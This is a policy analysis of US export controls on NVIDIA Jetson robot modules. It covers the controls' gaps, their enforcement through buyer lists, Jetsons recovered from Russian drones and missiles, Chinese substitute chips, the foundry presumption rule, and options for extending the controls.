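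This gap probably exists because the limit is old, as it is hard to believe that the Bureau of Industry and Security intended it. The bureau's December 2024 copy, *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744*, has the same wording, and when the bureau amended the list in August 2026, it added some drones and drone software but left the computer entries alone. Other powers partly cover the gap. The bureau can tell a seller that a particular shipment of any item needs a licence because of the risk of military use. The bureau's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* also requires a licence when a seller knows that an item is for Chinese military intelligence, even if the separate list omits that item.

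### One module, three buyers

This example assumes that the seller of a Jetson Orin NX, a mid-range module, lists it under 5A992.c. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims* gives the module's peak as 157 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers and sparsity. That makes its TPP about 630, or 13 percent of the 4,800 limit, so the performance-based chip controls don't apply here.

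Suppose a company in Shenzhen that builds warehouse robots orders 500 modules below the performance line. The seller checks the company and everyone else involved in the transaction against the government's lists, and asks what the modules are for. If none of them is listed and the answers make sense, the seller can ship without a licence and without telling the bureau. But if the company's website also shows a four-legged robot with a rifle on its back, the seller has to find out more before it ships. If some of the modules are for armed robots for the army, the seller needs a licence. It may need one even if all 500 are for warehouse robots, because a company that makes armed robots for the army is arguably a military end user itself.

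A seller whose customer is DJI, the Chinese drone maker, can tell that it must apply for a licence without asking any of this, because the bureau put DJI on the Entity List in December 2020. Even a single module for a crop-spraying drone needs a licence, and the seller should expect a refusal. Selling through an unlisted trading company doesn't remove the requirement if the seller knows that DJI is the real customer, but a seller who doesn't know sees only an ordinary sale to a trader.

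A company in Moscow that wants the module for surveying fields is worse off than the Shenzhen company, although its purpose is just as peaceful. The seller needs a licence because the module has a code and is going to Russia, and in practice turns the order down. If the module is for a weapon, the bureau has a policy of denial, with an exception only for basic food and medicine. That policy is stricter than the presumption of denial it applies to China.

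The rules also cover re-exports, so a shop in Germany or Hong Kong with Jetsons in stock needs a US licence to send one to Moscow. But the US government has much less power over a small foreign reseller than over a distributor in California, and the reseller's order looks exactly like the Shenzhen company's. The controls on Russia are very strict for the last sale in the chain, but for earlier sales they rely on sellers noticing that something is wrong.

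### Unitree and the Pentagon's list

On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Unitree, the Chinese maker of humanoid and four-legged robots, to its list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list. This list restricts Pentagon purchases from the companies on it, unlike the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies.

Hindustan Times' *U.S. Expands List of Chinese Tech Companies it Says Assists Beijing’s Military* explains that companies on the 1260H list cannot do business with the US military. The June update added around two dozen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. Dr. Web's *Unitree auf US-Militärliste* (2026), written for German businesses that use Chinese robots, puts the total at 188 and notes that a listing does not trigger sanctions. A ban on new direct Pentagon contracts with listed companies took effect on 30 June 2026, and a ban on buying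 their products through intermediaries follows in June 2027. These rules do not restrict what NVIDIA may sell to Unitree.

The Pentagon's decision could still affect a sale of modules indirectly. It gives a seller a good reason to ask Unitree about military customers, and a seller who didn't ask would find it harder to claim ignorance later. But the Pentagon applies its own criteria, and its label does not make Unitree a military end user under the export rules.

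Unitree does not appear to have been on the Entity List in mid-2026. Reuters reported in June that the bureau had added no companies since the previous October, and the reports of the Pentagon's decision mention no export ban on Unitree. The bureau can add companies at any time, so a seller has to check the list before each shipment. DJI is on both the Entity List and the Pentagon's list, so it cannot buy American parts without a licence or sell to the Pentagon, which listed it in 2022, though American consumers went on buying its drones.

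More robot makers may follow. According to Reuters, which doesn't name the companies, the government had selected Chinese makers of drones and robot dogs for China's military as potential targets. Listings for more than 100 companies of all kinds were awaiting publication because officials wanted to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the gap since October was the longest in more than a decade. The bureau did not explain the gap, saying only that it uses the list and other tools every day.

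The delay matters more for embedded modules than for data-centre accelerators. An H100 needs a licence for China whoever buys it, but a Jetson needs one only if the bureau has listed the buyer or the seller knows of a military connection, and listing is the main way the government tells sellers about such connections. One of Reuters' sources made this point about several Chinese companies that supplied parts for Russian drones whose wreckage Polish authorities recovered in September 2025. The companies are obscure, so an American supplier may not know what they do.

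### Jetson modules in Russian weapons

Ukraine's military intelligence service (GUR or HUR) takes apart captured and crashed Russian weapons and lists their foreign components in an online database, War and Sanctions. The German broadcaster DW has described the database in its coverage of German transistors in Russian drones. Most of what is known about Russia's use of Jetsons comes from this database, and the quality of the evidence varies considerably from weapon to weapon.

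The GUR published its teardown of the V2U strike drone in June 2025. The drone carried a small Chinese computer, made by Leetop, with a Jetson Orin as its central processor. Odessa Journal's *Ukraine exposes Russian V2U drone tech and supply chain* identifies the computer as the A203 model; Tom's Hardware later identified it as the A603. The drone searches for and selects targets by itself. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* reports that it has only one satellite-navigation module and probably navigates by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. The GUR attributed this to Ukrainian jamming.

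The claim that the MS001, a version of the Iranian-designed Shahed, also uses a Jetson Orin rests on a Ukrainian general's LinkedIn post. *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) relayed the claim. The post is much weaker evidence than a published teardown.

The best-documented case is the Molniya, a cheap, mass-produced fixed-wing drone. In the summer of 2026, one struck an apartment building in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians at a petrol station. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* summarises the New York Times investigation. Operators had launched the drone towards the petrol station, but onboard software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks chose the final aim point. The drone flew in a group of about six that sent no radio signals. The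 modules were unencrypted, so investigators could read the terrain images and the code that specified which objects to attack. NVIDIA confirmed to the New York Times that the modules in the photographs were Jetson Orins. Some months earlier, TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* had treated the drone's use of the Orin as speculation.

In August 2026 the GUR reported a Jetson in the **S-71 Monokhrom**, a new air-launched cruise missile with a range of up to 300 kilometres and a 250-kilogram warhead. The identification is based on a chip marking, TE980M-A1, which matches the Orin NX. The GUR published photographs, but Centrum.cz's *Ukrajinská rozvědka* (2026) reports that nobody had independently confirmed the find. The module's function is also uncertain. ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026)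 quotes the GUR as saying only that it "may indicate" the use of AI. Analysts think the module processes images from a Chinese camera to guide the missile at the end of its flight.

Centrum.cz also cites a report by Gamers Nexus, an American hardware-review channel, that Jetson chips are common in Russia's Zala Z20 reconnaissance drones and occasionally found in the older Z16. If that is right, a second group of investigators has found the chips in Russian drones, this time in ones used for spotting rather than attack.

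None of these reports gives a number of modules. They show which types of weapon have contained a Jetson, and a single module is enough to put a type on the list. The closest any of them comes to a rate is describing Jetsons as "common" in the Z20.

NVIDIA's answer has changed a little over time. In 2025 it told Tom's Hardware that Jetson Orins are consumer-grade products for students, developers and start-ups, that they are not available in Russia, and that it would cut off any distributor it found breaking the export rules. The 2026 version, which HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* gives in full, adds that used Jetsons are available from many resellers. It also includes the admission that "we cannot track products after they are sold". The promise to cut off supplies has become a promise of "appropriate action" against customers who violate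 the rules. (Location verification, a technical check that a chip is where its owner says it is, is one proposed remedy.)

Resale is a real problem, but the module in the missile seems more likely to have been bought new through a trader. Tom's Hardware reads the chip's markings as a packaging date of March 2025, and HotHardware reads them as October 2025. The module was then sold, taken to Russia and built into a missile that Russia launched by August 2026, ten to seventeen months after packaging. A first owner could have used the module and resold it in that period, but that would have left less time for the other steps.

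Both outlets also describe Jetsons as outside the US export controls. This is right about the performance limits, which is why the modules are so easy to buy in most of the world, but it is wrong about Russia. Anyone who knowingly sent the modules there without a licence broke US rules, and changing the TPP limits would not have affected that.

### The Common High Priority List

To help sellers and customs officers spot goods on their way to Russia, the United States, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom jointly maintain the Common High Priority List, which covers 50 types of goods that Russia wants for its weapons. The European Commission's *List of Common High Priority Items* (2023) reports that Ukraine's investigators had found such goods in weapons including the Kalibr and Kh-101 cruise missiles and the Orlan-10 drone. The list identifies each type by its six-digit customs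 code, which traders declare at borders everywhere, including in countries that have not sanctioned Russia and do not use American classification codes.

The common high priority items list for Russia sanctions has four tiers. The first has four codes for integrated circuits, starting with 8542.31, which covers processors. The second has five codes, for communications and navigation equipment, certain capacitors and electrical parts. GovDiff's *Russia sanctions common high priority items list* (2024), a copy of the British version, shows code 8471.50, for computer processing units, in the third tier. The fourth tier is mainly equipment for making and testing electronics.

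It is not obvious which code applies to a Jetson. A bare processor would belong under 8542.31, in the top tier. A module with a processor, memory and other parts on one board could plausibly count as a processing unit under 8471.50, two tiers down. The difference matters because the bureau directed its strongest advice at the nine codes in the top two tiers. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Best Practices to Prevent High-Priority Items From Being Diverted* describes a sample form the bureau published for those codes, in which the customer certifies what it will do with the goods. Jetsons declared under 8471.50 would be on the list, but not among the goods for which the bureau recommended the form.

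Mohawk Global's *BIS Urges Companies to Require End-User Statements to Prevent Diversion to Russia* notes that the bureau "strongly recommends" end-user statements but that the law does not require them. A dishonest buyer can also sign one. Their main use is probably to make sellers ask about the end user and to leave a record that makes it harder for either side to claim a misunderstanding later.

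The codes are also a poor tool for measuring the flow of modules. The six-digit code for processing units, 8471.50, covers Jetsons along with many ordinary computers. If a country near Russia suddenly tripled its imports under that code, investigators would have reason to look closer, but they couldn't tell from the figures whether the shipments were robot modules or office PCs.

### How much do the controls prevent?

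The recovered modules are good evidence that Russia can still get such modules. OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* points out that NVIDIA closed its Russian offices and stopped direct sales in 2022, a year before it released the Orin NX. The module in the missile therefore cannot have come from stock that Russia bought before the war. The GUR has an interest in the finding, since it used the missile to call for tighter sanctions, but NVIDIA, which has no such interest, confirmed the modules from the Molniya.

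It is much less clear where the controls failed. A chip's markings show the model, the packaging date and perhaps the batch, but not the chain of buyers. The Jetson in the V2U was inside a Chinese company's finished computer, so NVIDIA or a distributor may have sold it legally in China, and any number of firms could have handled the computer afterwards. The teardown doesn't establish that Leetop sold anything to Russia.

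The recovered parts also don't show how many shipments the controls prevented. Suppose that Russian buyers got 9,000 modules last year. The controls would have worked far better if those buyers had tried to get 100,000 than if they had tried to get 10,000, but the wreckage in Ukraine would look the same. Sellers also have little reason to publish the orders they refuse.

The controls' effect on price is also unknown. Controls that fail to stop a purchase can still make it more expensive, slower and less reliable. A German shop sells the Orin NX for €685, according to Tom's Hardware. If a chain of middlemen tripled that to about €2,000, the increase would hardly matter for a cruise missile. But it could mean that only a few Molniya drones get a Jetson, since Russia builds the Molniya in large numbers because it is cheap. The same controls could therefore be nearly useless against one weapon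 and fairly effective against another, and the GUR's list of components would not show the difference.

Only some of the blame belongs to the treatment of AI chips in particular. UNITED24 Media's *British Raspberry Pi Found Powering Russia's Geran Strike Drone Despite Sanctions* reports that Russia began building the Raspberry Pi 4, a British hobby computer, into its Geran drones in 2023. Russia has evidently had the same success with this simpler board, which is just as widely available. Both products are hard to control because they are small, cheap and sold by many resellers, which has nothing to do with the TPP limits or the data-centre exclusion.

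Investigators already recover many Molniyas, and they could provide better evidence by publishing what share of each month's wrecks contained a Jetson and what the others had instead. A falling share would suggest that modules were getting scarcer or more expensive. Prices from Russian resellers would help even more, because they could be compared directly with the €685 price in Germany.

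## Can Chinese robot makers replace US modules with chips of their own?

Chinese robot makers can buy domestic chips that rival NVIDIA's cheaper robot modules on advertised speed, but they would have to rework and retest their software to use them. NVIDIA's best modules are harder to replace. The Chinese chips closest to the Jetson Thor come from the car industry, and the most advanced of them need manufacturing processes that are scarce in China. Factories in Taiwan and South Korea have those processes, but a US rule, the foundry presumption, restricts what they may make for Chinese designers. A Chinese company can therefore find it easier to import a Jetson than to have a weaker chip of its own design made abroad.

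### How far Unitree depends on Jetson

The best-documented case is Unitree, which shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025 and claims to rank first worldwide. Unitree's *招股说明书* (2026), the May prospectus for its Shanghai listing, puts imported materials bought through Chinese agents at about 20 percent of its spending on materials. The company warns that tighter American export controls could disrupt these purchases. DealStreetAsia's *Humanoid robot maker Unitree targets $9b valuation in Shanghai IPO* reports a similar warning in the August sale prospectus.

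Unitree does not say what it imports, so Kharon, an American company that researches sanctions and supply-chain risks, examined its suppliers. Unitree buys modules and development boards of an unnamed international brand from a Beijing company called Plink, and the only such brand in Plink's online listings is NVIDIA's Jetson. NVIDIA has also named Unitree as an early adopter of the Jetson AGX Thor. Another supplier, Shanghai Yaoli, provides cameras and core boards from a foreign brand that appears to be Intel.

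This is good evidence that Unitree uses Jetsons, but it doesn't show how many. In its May table of its five largest suppliers for 2025, Unitree names only Yaoli, which accounted for 4.7 percent of purchases, and identifies the other four by letter.

Unitree's accounts put a rough ceiling on its spending on US modules. The company spent 794 million yuan on materials in 2025. If the 20 percent import share held that year, its imports cost about 159 million yuan, or $23 million. It built 31,748 robots, so it spent an average of about 5,000 yuan ($725) per robot on imported parts. That is roughly the German retail price of a mid-range Jetson Orin NX, and the money also had to cover cameras and other parts. Unitree presumably pays less than retail, so this budget could have covered a cheap Jetson in most of its robots or an expensive one in a minority.

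Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, told Kharon that the 20 percent figure understates Unitree's dependence on foreign technology. His research found that the company also relies on critical Japanese and German components. That is a fair reason not to treat the other 80 percent as independent of foreign technology. It matters less for the Jetson estimate, because a module bought from a distributor should count as an import unless a Chinese supplier has already built it into a finished computer.

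A part's share of spending is also a poor guide to how hard it is to replace. Unitree says it keeps several suppliers for each type of material, but this offers little protection when every distributor gets its Jetsons from NVIDIA.

The more expensive robots probably contain the best modules. Unitree's four-legged robots sold for an average of 30,300 yuan in 2025, and its humanoids for 166,400. The Thor developer kit costs $3,499, or about 24,000 yuan, which is four-fifths of the average price of a four-legged robot and a seventh of that of a humanoid. According to its product specifications, Unitree uses an ordinary eight-core processor in the basic G1 humanoid and offers a Jetson Orin in the developer version.

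Most of these robots don't yet run software that needs the most powerful modules. Unitree's products use its motion-control models, and some, including the G1, also have language models. But at the end of 2025 the company had not yet put its robot foundation models into products on a large scale and was still testing them at sites such as its own factory. It plans to spend 2.0 billion of the 4.2 billion yuan budgeted for its listing projects on developing models. If the foundation models move from trials into products, Unitree will need more powerful modules than it does now. The company describes real-time computing platforms as a weak point in the industry's supply chain.

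The evidence for other companies is weaker. NVIDIA also named UBTech, which sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, among the Chinese companies adopting the Thor. The list doesn't show how many of their robots contain the module, so claims that most Chinese humanoids run on Jetson are press estimates.

### The Chinese alternatives

Rockchip, Huawei, Black Sesame and D-Robotics, which grew out of the vehicle-chip designer Horizon Robotics, all sell chips for machines and cameras. The table lists the makers' advertised computing rates for products announced by 2025, and each product's TPP, the US export-control score. Chinese makers often don't say whether their rates are dense or assume sparsity. The TPP figures treat the Chinese rates as dense, so a product whose rate assumes sparsity has half the TPP shown.

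| Chip or module | Main use | 8-bit operations a second | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockchip RK3588 | Cameras, small robots | 6 trillion | 48 |
| Huawei Ascend 310 | Cameras, industrial computers | 22 trillion | 176 |
| Black Sesame A1000 | Vehicles | 58 trillion | 464 |
| D-Robotics RDK S100 | Robots | 80 trillion | 640 |
| Horizon Journey 6P | Vehicles | 560 trillion | 4,480 |
| *Jetson Orin NX* | *Robots, drones* | *78 trillion, dense* | *about 630* |
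| *Jetson T5000* | *Robots* | *517 trillion, dense* | *4,140* |

The RDK S100 matches the Orin NX in rated computing performance, and the Journey 6P comes close to the T5000. The modules differ more in memory. A typical robot foundation model needs around 10 gigabytes, so it would just fit into the RDK S100's 12 gigabytes but would need more compression to fit into the 8 gigabytes of Huawei's Ascend 310 module. The T5000 has 128 gigabytes, enough to run a much larger model or several at once.

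Carmakers have gone further. Xpeng advertises its Turing chip at about 750 trillion operations a second and puts three in its Iron humanoid, which shows that a Chinese company can build an advanced humanoid without a Jetson. But Xpeng can spread the cost of designing a chip over its cars. Unitree spent 145 million yuan (about $21 million) on all its research and development in 2025, far less than an advanced chip usually costs to design, so a company of its size will probably have to buy its chips from another company.

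### What switching costs

Most of the work of replacing a Jetson is in software. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Weighs New Export Controls on Nvidia's Jetson Robotics Chips* (2026), a company that switches would probably have to revise its software, optimise its models again and test the result, possibly on a slower chip.

The main obstacle is CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for writing programs that run on its GPUs. Code written for CUDA doesn't run on a Huawei or Rockchip processor, so a robot maker would have to replace every part of its software that relies on CUDA or on an NVIDIA library built on it. Motor control usually runs on general-purpose processor cores and should be fairly easy to move, especially since many Chinese chips have Arm cores, as NVIDIA's Jetson modules do. Camera processing and model inference are much more likely to depend on NVIDIA's software.

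To move a model to a new chip, a developer converts it with the chip maker's software and doesn't have to retrain it from scratch. If the new chip doesn't support an operation the model uses, the developer has to rewrite that part of the model or run it on the slower general-purpose cores. Compressing the model for the new chip can also change its outputs slightly, because chips support different number formats.

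The robot maker then has to test the whole machine again, because even if the model's outputs stay the same, a longer delay can make the robot pause halfway through a task. *VLA-HWBench* showed that a chip's advertised speed doesn't reliably predict this delay, so a team could switch to a chip with the same TPP and still find that its model runs far too slowly.

Switching modules also means changing some hardware. Unitree designs its own computing boards and leaves out connections that a robot doesn't need, which saves space but ties the design more closely to one module. A different module would need a new board and probably different cooling.

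The amount of work needed to switch chips depends heavily on who writes the robot's software. The maker of a delivery robot controls all of the software and can adapt it once. Unitree sells many of its robots to universities and technology companies that write their own programs, and it has published 43 open-source projects to help them. If it replaced the Jetson in its developer models, many of these customers would have to adapt their code too. More than 40 percent of Unitree's revenue comes from abroad, where customers could choose a competitor's robot that still had a Jetson. Unitree might therefore keep Jetsons in its developer models and put Chinese chips in robots whose software it controls.

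### How the foundry presumption works

A Chinese designer that wants an advanced chip made abroad has to hire a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The US rule for foundries dates from January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that foundries could not reliably tell whether a customer's chip exceeded the performance limits. Customers could misstate a chip's performance, and contracts could forbid the foundry from analysing the design. A customer could also order a modest chip and have another company package it into a more powerful product.

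The bureau had earlier told foundries to be suspicious of products with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. It then concluded that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the limits too. The 2025 rule therefore relies on facts that the foundry and the packaging company can check themselves. They had to comply from 31 January 2025. In its original form, the rule worked as follows:

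1. **Check the manufacturing process.** The rule covers logic chips, which process data, if the foundry makes them at the "16/14 nanometer node" or a more advanced one. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) notes that the bureau tied its definition of this node to a white paper by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers.
2. **Presume that the chip is controlled.** WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) explains that the foundry has to presume both that the chip is a 3A090.a item and that its designer intended or marketed it for data centres.
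3. **Check the designer.** The presumption can be lifted if the designer is "approved", which means that the bureau has put it on a list, or "authorized", a status for designers from Taiwan and allied countries.
4. **Otherwise, check the packaging and count the transistors.** The foundry can package the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of Country Group D:5, or an approved company can do it. Whichever does so must attest that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
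5. **If neither check lifts the presumption, get a licence.**

The transistor count covers everything in the package, so splitting one large chip into several pieces and rejoining them doesn't avoid the limit. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* gives higher limits of 35 billion transistors for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, with no separate figure for 2028. These limits apply only to products without high-bandwidth memory, so leaving that memory out allows a somewhat larger chip but doesn't remove the limit.

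An authorized designer has to give the foundry certain information, including a form about the end user, which the foundry passes on to the Bureau of Industry and Security, according to Wilson Sonsini. From April 2026 the status was due to depend on an application for approval and to last only 180 days. The bureau's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the April date to 31 December 2026. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the bureau, told S&P Global that the extension preserved the status quo for designers in allied countries. A Chinese robot maker could therefore buy a chip from a Taiwanese or Japanese designer instead of NVIDIA, though it would still depend on a foreign supplier and on American rules.

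### A Chinese vehicle chip under the rule

Nio, a Shanghai carmaker, says its NX9031 vehicle chip has more than 50 billion transistors and is made on a 5-nanometre process. It also claims that one NX9031 matches the performance of four Orin X chips, NVIDIA's previous generation of vehicle chip. NVIDIA advertises the Orin X at 254 trillion operations a second with sparsity, so four of them would perform about 508 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second. A chip equal to that would have a TPP of 4,064.

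This is below 4,800, and Nio designed the chip for cars. If the estimate is right, the data-centre exclusion applies and the NX9031 needs no licence on performance alone. The foundry presumption leads to a different result:

- The 5-nanometre process is more advanced than 16/14 nanometres, so the presumption applies.
- Nio is not from Taiwan or an allied country, so it cannot be an authorized designer. It would need the bureau's approval.
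- More than 50 billion transistors is above the original limit of 30 billion, and also above the later limits of 35 and 40 billion.

The foundry would therefore need a licence to send Nio the finished chips. The data-centre exclusion doesn't help, because the foundry must presume that the chip doesn't qualify. Nio's data sheet can't overcome that presumption, although one from an approved designer could.

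The TPP estimate may be wrong. If Nio's chip performs 1,016 trillion dense operations a second, its TPP is 8,128 and it is a controlled item even without the presumption. A foundry would also find it hard to judge Nio's claim, which is why the bureau preferred to count transistors.

Most robot chips were under the original limit of 30 billion transistors. NVIDIA's Orin has about 17 billion, and a Chinese chip of that size could have qualified with suitable packaging. The bureau removed this option for Chinese designers in November 2026, even for small camera and drone chips. A designer could still use a process older than 16/14 nanometres, but the chip would be slower or use more power.

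### What the foundries did, and what SMIC can make

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began restricting Chinese customers before the 2025 rule. Reuters reported in November 2024 that the US government had ordered TSMC to stop supplying those customers with certain advanced chips often used for AI. In February 2025 the trade press reported that TSMC was also holding back Chinese designers' chips at 16 nanometres and below unless an approved company packaged them. The 2025 rule applies to foundries generally, so moving an order to Samsung would not avoid it.

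It is less clear how strictly the rule applied after that. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) notes that the bureau published it one day after the AI Diffusion Rule, which included a worldwide licence requirement. The bureau designed the two rules to work together, but in May 2025 the government announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. A year later, Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, argued that this had also released TSMC and other foundries from the extra checks meant to keep their chips from Chinese front companies. According to Khaleej Times' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026), he said new official guidance had not fixed the problem, and TSMC declined to comment.

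The gap probably mattered most for chips sent to countries other than China, because the bureau already required a licence to send controlled chips to China. Even so, Nio began delivering cars with the NX9031 in March 2025 and later put the chip in cheaper models. The rule therefore did not immediately stop Nio from using the chip, but this doesn't show that the rule failed, because the foundry may have had a licence or Nio may have received enough chips before the rule applied.

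The main alternative inside China is SMIC, the country's largest foundry. US rules do little in practice to restrict its sales to Chinese designers. In 2023 a teardown of a Huawei phone revealed a processor that SMIC had made with a 7-nanometre-class process. NVIDIA's Orin uses an older 8-nanometre process from Samsung, so SMIC should be able to make a comparable chip. The Thor's chip is harder to match because it uses a more advanced process from TSMC. An equally fast chip from SMIC would need more silicon and power, a serious drawback in a battery-powered robot.

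SMIC also lacks the most advanced lithography machines, so its best chips are more expensive and it has to discard more of them. Huawei's phone processors and data-centre accelerators compete for the same production lines. But robots need very few chips. If each chip measures 450 square millimetres, about 125 fit on a standard wafer. If half of those are faulty, about 500 wafers would supply all the robots Unitree built in 2025, which is a small order for a foundry that processes thousands of wafers a month. Factory capacity is therefore unlikely to stop Unitree from having its own chip. The greater difficulty is paying for a design that would go into only about 30,000 robots a year, so a replacement is more likely to come from a company such as D-Robotics, which can sell one design to many robot makers.

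## Should export controls be extended to robot modules?

On 30 November 2026 EconoTimes, a small financial news site, reported that US officials were considering tighter export rules for NVIDIA's Jetson processors. The officials had not decided which models to cover, if any, but the Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin were among the possibilities. The report is unconfirmed. It names no official or earlier source and includes no comment from the Commerce Department or NVIDIA, and no larger outlet appears to have published the same story.

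Public statements that week were about data-centre chips. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, told CNN that the United States would have to tighten controls if it turned out that the newest chips had reached China, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced stricter export safeguards, which CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes as measures for advanced chips and data centres.

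Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. The committee's notice of the hearing did not list Jetsons as a topic. The chairman, Tim Scott, opened with chip smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access to advanced chips (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Reuters' summary in The Straits Times, *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*, covers smuggling and Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought NVIDIA chips, but does not mention robots.

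The Commerce Department could still restrict Jetsons without Congress's approval, but it would be hard to write a rule that covers robot modules without also covering many other products. A rule based on performance limits would do this badly, and one that lists products by name would do it only somewhat better. Restricting exports to military buyers would have few side effects and is the only extension with a good case for it.

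### Lowering the performance limit

The data-centre exclusion ends at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. If the Bureau of Industry and Security lowered this limit to 4,000, the Jetson T5000, at 4,140, would come under the controls. So would the RTX 4090D and its successor, the RTX 5090D, gaming cards that NVIDIA designed for China with a TPP just under 4,800.

The control would have few side effects, but it would achieve little. NVIDIA also sells the T4000, a smaller Thor module with a TPP of 2,400 and the same memory speed as the T5000. Memory speed is the main limit on how fast a Thor runs the robot model π0, so a Chinese robot maker could probably switch to the T4000 and lose little speed on similar models.

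If the bureau lowered the limit to 2,400 to include the T4000, the limit would also cover fast gaming cards and laptops, but still no Orin module. Even the AGX Orin has a TPP of only 1,100, and the lowest limit in the chip entry itself is 1,600, so the bureau would have to rewrite the entry to cover Orin modules. A limit low enough to include the Orin Nano, which has a TPP of about 270, would also cover ordinary consumer electronics. Microsoft requires a "Copilot+ PC" to perform at least 40 trillion operations a second, which at 8 bits is a TPP of 320. Apple advertises 35 trillion for the AI circuits in several recent iPhones, which is a TPP of 280 if the figure is for 8-bit numbers.

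The "Jetson Nano" in the EconoTimes report may be the original 2019 model, which performs about 0.47 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is below 8, so if officials want to include that board, they can't sensibly do it with a performance limit.

### Deleting the data-centre exclusion

The bureau could instead delete the exclusion, so that robot, gaming and vehicle chips were subject to the same limits as data-centre chips. The RTX 5070, a gaming card that NVIDIA launched at $549, would then need a licence for China. NVIDIA advertises 988 trillion operations a second at 4 bits with sparsity. Without sparsity, the figure is half that, 494 trillion, and multiplying 494 by 4 bits gives a TPP of 1,976. The chip measures about 263 square millimetres, so its performance density is 7.5. Both values exceed the thresholds in 3A090.a.2, which are a TPP of 1,600 and a performance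 density of 5.92.

The table applies the same calculation to other products. Its first two columns of answers apply if the bureau keeps the exclusion but ends it at a lower TPP.

| Product | TPP | Covered if exclusion ends at 4,000? | Covered if it ends at 2,400? | Covered if bureau deletes it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano | about 270 | No | No | No |
| Jetson Orin NX | about 630 | No | No | No |
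| Jetson AGX Orin | 1,100 | No | No | No |
| Jetson T4000 | 2,400 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Jetson T5000 | 4,140 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Orin X (vehicles) | about 1,020 | No | No | No |
| DRIVE AGX Thor (vehicles) | about 4,000 | Borderline | Yes | Yes |
| RTX 5070 (laptop) | about 1,600 | No | No | Borderline |
| RTX 5070 Ti (laptop) | about 1,980 | No | No | Yes |
| RTX 5090 (laptop) | about 3,650 | No | Yes | Yes |
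| RTX 5070 (gaming card) | about 1,980 | No | No | Yes |
| RTX 5080 (gaming card) | about 3,600 | No | Yes | Yes |

Deleting the exclusion would therefore extend licensing requirements to fairly ordinary gaming laptops but not to any Orin module, including the types that Ukrainian investigators have found in Russian weapons.

It would also affect trade well beyond China. A distributor might need a licence to send gaming laptops to São Paulo, since Brazil is one of the five diversion-risk countries. Manufacturers assemble many of the world's laptops in China, and NVIDIA would need licences or a new exemption to supply the factories that build them for American customers.

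The licence exceptions would need rewriting too. Outside data centres, they apply to 3A090.a chips with a TPP of at least 4,800. If the bureau deleted the exclusion but left the exceptions unchanged, an exporter could use the 25-day notice procedure to send China a future module with a TPP of 5,000, but might need a full licence for the slower T5000.

### Naming products

A rule that named Jetson modules would not affect gaming cards or laptops. The government did something similar in April 2025, when it told NVIDIA by letter that the H20 needed a licence for export to China. A letter is quick, but it binds only the company that receives it, and many resellers stock Jetsons. To bind them as well, the bureau would have to list the modules by name in the Commerce Control List.

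Robot makers could then look for a similar product with a different name. NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a desktop computer for AI developers, has the same memory capacity and bandwidth as the T5000 (128 gigabytes at 273 gigabytes a second) and roughly half its TPP. The Spark weighs a little over a kilogram, so a humanoid could carry one. However, it lacks the T5000's camera connections, and the robot maker would have to redesign the power supply and cooling.

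Naming the chips inside the modules would make this harder, but NVIDIA also uses the Orin and Thor families in cars. It has announced Chinese carmakers including BYD and Li Auto as customers for its Thor vehicle computer, and they would need licences under a rule that officials meant for robots.

The bureau could also define the controlled modules by their hardware features. For instance, it could control any module with a TPP above 500 that connects directly to cameras and to CAN wiring. This would cover the Orin NX and everything above it, along with competing American modules, but not laptops. However, it would also cover vehicle computers, and a manufacturer could avoid the control by moving the connections to a separate board. Officials would have to keep revising the definition, which is a lot of work for a product that can cost a few hundred dollars.

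### Controlling buyers and uses

The bureau already requires licences for many sales to Chinese military users, but an old test based on 64-bit arithmetic probably keeps NVIDIA's Thor vehicle computer off the list of covered items. If the bureau removed that test, a seller who knew that a customer built weapons would need a licence for the Thor and for older Jetsons. The change would also affect ordinary computers sold to Chinese military users. Sales of Jetsons, gaming cards, laptops and car computers to civilian buyers would need no new licences, although companies with some military business could expect more questions.

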